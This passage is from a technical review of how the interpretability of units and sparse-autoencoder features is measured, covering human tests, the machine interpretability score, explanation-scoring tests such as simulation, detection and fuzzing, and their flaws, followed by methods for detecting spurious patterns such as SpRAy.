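Participants were right about 80% of the time, and neither larger models nor larger training sets improved their accuracy. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Real photographs were more useful as examples than synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

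The 80% also came from the easiest version of the test, in which the new images were among the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with less extreme new images. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that scored well in the easiest version did not always score well in the harder ones, so a good score may describe only a unit's most extreme behaviour.

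Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more basic flaw. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly activating examples. If those all show corn, for instance, the new image with corn is probably the wrong answer.

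This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with a gain of 27 points against 23. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline. Dividing each gain by the room available gives a little under 60% for both models, so the data are weak evidence that either one is better.

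Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions over having no explanation, so their measure includes a baseline of this kind. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with such a baseline, a group of participants who see no examples. The experiment also changes the task so that both new images are copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and participants judge which copy activates the unit more. This helps separate features that often occur together. For a feather unit, covering the beak can show whether the unit responds to feathers or beaks, which is unclear from the photographs that activate it most because they mostly show birds.

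### Replacing the participants with software

Human tests are too expensive for a full scan. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the human participants with software that selected the new image most similar to one of the strongly activating examples. With the image-similarity measure they used, the software's selections matched people's reasonably well only in the early layers of a network.

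A newer similarity measure, tuned to human judgements, worked much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used it to define the machine interpretability score (MIS). Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a new image and a set of examples. The software first calculates how much better the correct matching fits than the reverse:

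$$d = \big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

It then converts $d$ into a probability of answering correctly, $p = \sigma(\alpha d)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$, but the similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying $d$ by 0.16 cannot produce a score above about 0.65. The reported scores go up to 0.99, so the researchers presumably divided $d$ by 0.16.

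For example, suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong examples and 0.35 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has 0.30 and 0.40. Then $d = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$, and with a divisor of 0.16, $p \approx 0.83$.

The score correlates closely with the 2023 human data, at 0.98 for whole-model averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. In a stronger test, the researchers used the MIS to choose, in each of two models, the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People found the first group much easier, and the correlation was 0.85.

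But the automated test has the same flaw as the human one. Suppose a unit's strongly activating images have nothing in common, so both new images have a similarity of 0.3 to them, while its weakly activating images all show corn. If $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the corn images and $q^+$ has 0.3, then $d = 0.3$ and $p \approx 0.87$. The unit looks interpretable although nobody could say what activates it. Close agreement with human answers does not rule out this error, because people also answer by matching $q^-$ to the corn images.

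### What 70 million scores showed

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, mostly because some models had more very low-scoring units than others. More accurate models tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Units in wider layers tended to score higher, which is consistent with width reducing superposition, but the researchers caution that width may be correlated with other differences, such as depth.

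They also followed one network through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours or basic shapes and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Even before training, the network scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. A high score therefore does not show that a unit has learned anything useful.

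GoogLeNet ranked first of the 835 models by MIS, whereas Bau and colleagues had ranked it below ResNet and VGG. Their method, Network Dissection, counted the distinct concepts detected in a network's last convolutional layer, and tripling the width of that layer in AlexNet raised the count. The MIS is averaged over all the units, so a network with many clear units and many unreadable ones can have a high concept count but a low MIS. An inspector looking for hidden patterns needs the scores of individual units, because either summary can hide the worst ones.

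The MIS gave mixed evidence on whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units already averaged 0.91, and SAE features scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, SAE features raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants cannot answer by elimination. Participants study a feature from a sparse autoencoder through a synthetic image and nine photographs, with heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

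The researchers score a click by the share of the photograph's pixels that are less active than the clicked pixel, rescaled so that a pixel of average activity scores 0.5. If 70% of pixels are below average and the clicked pixel is more active than 85% of all pixels, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.85-0.70)/(1-0.70) = 0.75$. The researchers score descriptions by how well the text matches the feature's top images, according to a model that compares text with pictures, and by how much different people's descriptions agree.

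They tested six models and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Two of the models were classifiers trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained more generally for reuse in many tasks. The larger classifier scored 86 out of 100 for clicks, while the foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. The foundation models' features were also harder to describe. Participants were most confident about the features of a foundation model called DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

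Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations between interpretability and classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. Correlations of this size could easily arise by chance with so few models, but they are also close to the −0.54 measured with the MIS across 835 models.

The strongest predictor of a good score was how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image. The clicking task might favour such features anyway, but they were also easier to describe. An engineer could immediately name a feature for the overall look of one scanner's images, yet it would score badly on the clicking task because there is no one place to click.

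### Ordinary activations, and text

All of these methods describe a unit by its strongest responses. Network Dissection ignores 99.5% of positions. The MIS uses the 200 most and 200 least activating images out of about 1.28 million and leaves out more than 99.9% of them. A drain unit could score perfectly and still respond weakly to pacemaker wires, and those weak responses might raise the predicted risk for many patients who have no drain.

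Results for images may not apply to text either. The MIS works because software can approximate people's judgements of which images look alike, and the paper that introduced it left the extension to language models open. Passages that activate the same unit may have little in common overall. For example, software that compared passages by topic would score the early neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length as meaningless.

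For text, researchers often ask a language model to judge the examples instead. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 features for each method it compares and gives GPT-4o the passages that activate each one most. GPT-4o then describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and scores it against fixed criteria. The paper checks these judgements against human annotators. But it samples only from features that have already passed filters for how strongly and how often they are active, so the average excludes the features that failed, which could easily include a rare pattern.

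## Scoring units by how well a written explanation predicts them

A language model can also write a description of a unit, and a second model can use that description to predict when the unit will be active. The unit's explanation score is the accuracy of these predictions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Most evaluations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) now rely on this method, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

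### From a description to an average

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper, open-source version called Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI. It has three stages:

1. Software records where each unit is active in 10 million tokens of text. A language model, the explainer, reads 40 short excerpts that activate the unit, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a description.
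2. A judge, which may be the same language model, receives the description and some new excerpts. It predicts where the unit is active, and the software compares its predictions with the recording.
3. The software averages the scores of many units to get a score for the whole SAE.

One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer's description was that the feature responds to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

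Bills and colleagues used a test called simulation. The judge predicts how active the unit is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the actual activations. Suppose a language model that reads X-ray reports has a unit for chest drains. On the five words "A chest drain is present" its activations are 0, 2, 8, 0 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 5, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. The judge's nonzero predictions are too high, but correlation ignores differences of scale.

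In Delphi's simpler detection test, the judge reads whole excerpts and predicts whether each one activates the unit. The score is often balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on active excerpts and its accuracy on inactive ones. If the judge is right about 8 of 10 active excerpts and 7 of 10 inactive ones, the score is $(0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75$, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing and detection can give the same description very different scores. Suppose a unit is active on the word "the", but only in contracts, and its description is just "the word 'the'". The description scores well on fuzzing because the marks fall on "the" in active excerpts and mostly on other words in inactive ones. It scores badly on detection because almost every inactive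 excerpt also contains "the".

Paulo and colleagues estimated what each test costs with the model Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 100 excerpts per unit. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, and measured how closely each score followed the ratings:

| Test | Cost per 100,000 units | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
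| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The range for simulation depends on whether the judge processes an excerpt in one pass or token by token. With only 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead could be due to chance.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose a unit gets a detection score of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The unit may be opaque, the explainer may have written a bad description, or the judge may have misapplied a good one.

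The explainer model can only describe patterns in the excerpts it is given. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the excerpts that activated a unit most strongly were short and specific but often failed on weaker activity. Descriptions based on the whole range of activity covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. The excerpts were only 32 tokens long, so a unit that tracks something across several paragraphs would probably get a poor description.

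Scores also depend on the judge. Smaller judges gave lower scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B did.

An inspector can investigate a low score by changing one part at a time. If a stronger judge raises the score with the same description, the problem was the first judge. If a specialist's description scores 0.9, the problem was the explainer. If neither change raises the score, the unit is more likely to be opaque, though somebody with more time might still find a good description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes leaving out the explainer. In one of its tests, the judge sees several excerpts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out.

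Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of only 0.6 that made the model produce words about reputation. For such cases they devised an intervention score. They strengthen the feature while the model generates text, then measure how much more likely a judge finds the description after reading that text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some of them had seemed opaque only because their explanations were based on inputs.

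A polysemantic unit causes a different problem, because no single concept describes it. One example is the neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If each accounts for a quarter of its active excerpts, the description "Korean text" gets a quarter of the active excerpts and all the inactive ones right, for a score of $(0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625$. A list of all four meanings could score much higher, even though the neuron would be just as polysemantic. And if the only active excerpts in the test were the strongest ones, and all of those were Korean, "Korean text" would get a perfect score.

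Explanation scores also leave out any activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because that activity belongs to no unit.

### Scores from a network that has learned nothing

A high score is also ambiguous. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and scored the features in the usual way. These features should score poorly if the scores reflect what a model has learned.

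They used the Pythia family of models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made three random versions of each. One had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, but one of them kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and judge them.

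In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Detection scores followed a similar pattern.

A random network can still produce clear features because it treats the same word in a consistent way. The word "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector and passes through the same random calculations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "Tuesday" and little else. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activity falls on token $t$, the spread (entropy) is

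$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on one token scores 0, and one active equally on eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the spread across tokens grew from early to later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not grow in the same way.

The scores are not exactly wrong here, because a "Tuesday" feature is easy to understand whether or not anybody trained the network. Zimmermann and colleagues also found above-chance scores in an untrained vision network. But a high average is not evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting a random network's score alongside the trained network's and measuring how abstract the features are, though they regard their own measure of spread as only a rough substitute for abstractness.

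They tested only one family of models on one kind of text, so the result may not extend to other data. They also don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A trustworthy score should drop when the description gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) turned this idea into two sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Both start with labels showing which inputs contain the concept a unit responds to, and both should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad.

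Suppose a unit is active in 10 of 10,000 excerpts, and a perfect description picks out exactly those 10. A narrow description picks out only 5 of them, while a broad one picks out all 10 and 10 others that don't activate the unit.

| Measure | Perfect description | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of active excerpts that fit the description | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of fitting excerpts that are active | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
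| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Half the excerpts the broad description picks out are inactive, yet its balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005 because those 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive excerpts. A detection test with 10 active excerpts and 10 random inactive ones would almost certainly miss the problem, since each inactive excerpt has only about a one in a thousand chance of being one of the errors.

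Oikarinen and colleagues applied the checks to 18 measures on vision and language models. A measure passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. Only five clearly passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection
- the F1-score, which combines precision and recall
- the area under the precision-recall curve

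On real networks, the extra labels noticeably lowered balanced accuracy for only 54% of units. The figure for AUC, which some studies use for detection and fuzzing, was 59%. Recall never fell. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", made almost no difference.

Simulation uses correlation, so it should pass this test, but it does so reliably only when the excerpts are sampled at random. To save money, Bills and colleagues mixed a unit's most active excerpts with random ones, and others did the same. With this mixture, the extra labels noticeably lowered the correlation for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% with an ordinary random sample.

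Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units with a known meaning, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, where the correct description is the class name. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation on ordinary samples scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation on the mixture scored 0.66.

The remedy is to use a measure that passes and to sample excerpts at their natural frequency, but this is expensive for rare units. A unit active in one excerpt in 10,000 may not be active in any of a sample of 100. At Delphi's prices, testing each description on 10,000 excerpts would cost about $59,000 per 100,000 units for detection alone. Picking inactive excerpts that come close to the description may be cheaper. For the chest-drain unit, these could include recipes that involve draining pasta.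 Paulo and colleagues agree that the choice of inactive excerpts needs more work.

### Passing the test without reading the description

Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way software builds the tests can give away the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and fuzzing results for SAE features. The tests covered 500 random features of GPT-2. A typical test has 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones. The active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software centres them on the feature's strongest activity, which falls on the ninth token 91% of the time.

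The ninth token is therefore almost always marked in the active excerpts and almost never in the inactive ones. A rule that ignores the description and accepts an excerpt whenever its ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models used as judges averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer one setting. If the marks in inactive excerpts fell at random positions instead, the rule would score only 0.880 and would beat the judges in about half of the tests. A second rule avoids this uncertainty by using only the number of marks, and it scores 0.969. Inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

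There is a limit to how well any such rule can do. If TV (total variation) is the largest possible difference between how often some arrangement of marks occurs in active and in inactive excerpts, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

Suppose the ninth token has a mark in 98% of active excerpts and 2% of inactive ones. The difference is 0.96, so a rule that checks only for that mark can score 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, the difference is zero and no rule based on marks alone can beat guessing.

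The current version of Delphi no longer centres the excerpts by default, but it has a different giveaway. It marks the same position in every inactive excerpt, while only 4.3% of active excerpts have a mark there. Rejecting every excerpt with a mark at that position scores 0.978.

Simulation tests have a weakness of their own. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most active excerpts first. Predicting full activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have exploited it. The comparison shows how much of the score a judge can earn by telling active excerpts from inactive ones, without knowing which token matters. Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation:

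$$r = \sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{uv}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages, and $u$ and $v$ are the shares of the true and predicted variation that lie between excerpts. The first term rewards finding the right tokens, and the second the right excerpts.

The judges may not have used the marks as a shortcut. In the first 50 features, Chen found 11 active excerpts with no mark in the centre, and each of three judges still accepted 9 or 10 of them. The judges also rejected all five inactive excerpts that had a central mark. There is no sign in this small sample that the judges relied on the marks' position, but it is unclear whether they used the number of marks.

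Chen also checked whether the flaws change which features look best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, ran simulation tests for 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on natural text cut at random points. Its average score fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the natural text, but the features ranked similarly on both (rank correlation 0.73). The excerpts also differed from the natural text in length and in the share of inactive text, so the giveaway may explain only part of the drop. The flaws are a bigger concern when a judge is trained on such data. A small network that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's excerpts scored 0.526 with descriptions and 0.438 when trained without any.

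Chen's remedies are to cut excerpts at random points, to give active and inactive excerpts the same distribution of marks, and to report the best score a rule can get without the description. Chen carried out the first but only worked out the second in theory. Another control gives the judge a different feature's description. With these wrong descriptions, Jev's score on the natural text fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Simulation can therefore measure whether a description helps, as long as the excerpts alone don't reveal the answer.

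### Repeating the test

A score should also stay roughly the same when somebody repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this on about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two language models. They changed the source of the text, the random draw of active excerpts, the explainer or the wording of the description, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

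$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The ICC (intraclass correlation) is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
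| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The first row is the most damaging, because the excerpts are drawn at random. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Some change is reasonable when the source of the text changes, since a feature for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia articles. But the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text.

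These differences did not show up in the averages. Across four sources of text, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. An average may therefore be steady enough to describe a whole SAE even when the scores of its individual features are not, which is a problem for a scan meant to find the most opaque features. Comparing averages between types of SAE also requires care. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

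Larger tests might do better. Van der Ben and colleagues took 320,000 tokens from each source, far fewer than Delphi's 10 million, so there were few excerpts for rare features. They also used only one judge. Their remedy is to repeat the evaluation with new draws before interpreting the results. They treat scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between the top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

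### Which units should count most

The last stage of the method averages the scores, giving every unit equal weight. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 990 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.5. The plain average is 0.896. If those 10 features produce 30% of the SAE's activity, weighting by activity lowers the average to 0.78.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this matters because people use SAE features as a set, for example to divide up the credit for a prediction. They call a suitable set a basis of atomic interpretable units and derive five requirements for it:

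- Each feature represents only one concept.
- Each concept has only one feature.
- Every relevant concept has a feature.
- No feature is permanently inactive.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.

An explanation score mainly measures the first of these. An SAE could have an excellent description for every feature and still have ten features for one concept and none for another.

To decide which features count most, Zhang and Wang use dominance, a feature's average share of the total activity:

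$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

One study samples features at every level of dominance and scores them with a new ranking test. A judge reads a description and three excerpts, with low, medium and high activity for that feature, and puts the excerpts in order. The score is the share of orderings that are completely right, so guessing gives about 17%. The test can catch errors that yes-or-no tests miss. In 80 artificial cases, the study compared a correct description with one that swapped medium and high activity. The ranking test scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, a version of simulation did so in 67, and yes-or-no tests did so in at most 22.

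Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%, a difference that an average over all features would hide. The difference is small, and it was absent in 35% of the SAEs and not significant in two of the seven SAE types. It still seems real, because it persisted with other explainers and judges and also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model had to judge anything.

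Their evidence on redundancy is stronger. They count two features as redundant if the cosine between their directions is above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active features overall.

For example, in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Each has a simple description, and they were active 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together. Their directions still had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. An inspector would not detect it from good explanation scores, and ablating one of the features would remove the shared effect in only some contexts.

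They describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance only measures activity in the SAE. A very active feature could have little effect on the output, so weighting features by the effect of ablating them would be more convincing. Even so, they sensibly recommend scoring the dominant features separately and checking them for near-duplicates before using an SAE to explain a model.

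### Which scores survive

No explanation score passes every test. Simulation on randomly drawn text has the best support, because it penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow and its scores depend heavily on having the right description. However, it takes the most compute, and it needs several draws to give a trustworthy score for a particular unit. Simulation on a mixture of top and random excerpts takes less compute but is much less trustworthy, which weakens many published simulation scores.

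Detection is still useful for a first pass. It was the least sensitive to the choice of explainer, and its excerpts have no marks that could reveal the answer to the judge. However, a good detection score can't rule out a description that is far too broad unless the inactive excerpts include near misses. Fuzzing is the hardest to justify using on its own. It agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' small sample, but its scores change with the wording of the description and its marks can reveal the answer. The ranking test is promising but too new to have been checked independently.

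A random network can score high on any of these measures, since a feature tied to one word is easy to describe however the judge is tested. Replacing explanation scores with other standard measures would not obviously help. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for image SAEs correlated neither with each other nor with the explanation score, while a user study supported a version of the explanation score based on image captions.

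In a search for opaque patterns, a single low score is a reason to repeat the test with new excerpts, another explainer and another judge. If the unit keeps scoring badly, it is worth having a specialist examine it.

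## Detecting patterns that cannot be justified

The drain unit in the hypothetical X-ray classifier would get an excellent explanation score, because the description "chest drains" predicts its activity almost perfectly. But a high score doesn't justify letting a diagnosis depend on the unit. Drains are a spurious pattern, meaning that they predict the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to what the label describes. Finding such patterns requires evidence that the model relies on them and a judgment, by a person or by software, about whether it should.

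### Why a good test score proves so little

Suppose the hospital tests two classifiers on 1,000 X-rays from its own archive. One responds only to drains, while the other responds only to the edge of the lung and correctly classifies 90% of patients, whether or not they have a drain.

| Group | Patients | Drain classifier | Lung-edge classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 490 | 100% | 90% |
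| Collapsed lung, no drain | 10 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy lung, drain | 10 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 490 | 100% | 90% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

A developer who judges by overall accuracy will choose the drain classifier. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the other classifier.

Testing on more X-rays from the same archive would not help, because a spurious pattern raises scores on training and test data alike. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Its example is software that should identify the mutations that drive cancer but learns to recognise the genes known for such mutations. Researchers in the field commonly avoid putting similar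 genetic sequences in both the training and test sets, but this does not solve the problem.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires enough patients in the rare groups as well as drain labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, each of the two rare groups had only 2 validation images, so a model's accuracy on either group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They concluded that choosing between models on such data is unreliable.

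### Clustering the explanations

Another approach is to sort a model's predictions by how the model reaches them. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

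SpRAy starts from heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the output score and shares it out backwards through the network. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the activation of neuron $j$ in the next layer, it receives a matching share of that neuron's relevance $R_j$:

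$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. The software repeats this until it reaches the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original score.

One heatmap explains one prediction, and a spurious pattern may be present in only some of the images. SpRAy therefore compares many heatmaps:

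1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. A common measure of the similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links, and look for a large gap between one eigenvalue and the next. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap, so the first four are only close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.
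5. Divide the heatmaps into that number of clusters and show the clusters to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horse photographs showed four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two relied on a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner, one for portrait photographs and the other for landscape. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag.

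The researchers then tested whether the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so the horse example only shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The aeroplane example is better evidence because SpRAy found a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the others, and on aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed a cluster of aeroplane heatmaps centred on this padding. Changing the padding method strongly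 affected the network's output.

A person still has to look at the clusters and decide which are faults. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes this easier for larger collections by plotting the images on a two-dimensional map, where clusters are visible at a glance.

SpRAy works less well on rare or complex patterns. Delzer and Bender used it to label which images contained a spurious feature, and found that it performed poorly when groups were very unequal in size. Some groups had 8 of the 800 training images, which is very few images to form a separate cluster. It also performed poorly on complex features, the most complex of which was a person's gender, which was correlated with blond hair in one dataset and affects many parts of a face at once.

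Heatmaps also show only where a model is responding. If it responds to both a background's texture and its colour, a heatmap can't separate them because they cover the same pixels. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the relevance of units deeper in the network, where different units may respond to texture and colour. But people can't view that relevance as a meaningful heatmap, so they have to work out what each cluster means from its images.

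### The units behind one class

Another method starts from the neurons that contribute to a class and examines what each one responds to. Singla and Feizi did this for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by ranking a network's neurons by their average contribution to each class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that this line of work left it unclear how much harm the suspicious features do, because adding noise to them had about the same effect on accuracy as adding noise to the proper ones.

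Neuhaus and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the classifier labels a photograph of a feeder with no birds "hummingbird".

Their network has 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. For each class, the software multiplies every neuron's activation by its weight for that class, which gives the neuron's contribution to the class score. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of numbers varies, to the contributions for that class's training images. The class score becomes a constant plus a sum of component contributions:

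$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Suppose the constant for hummingbirds is 2, and a photograph of an empty feeder gets −1 from a bird component and 6 from a feeder component. The total is 7, so if no other class scores above 5, the network labels the photograph "hummingbird".

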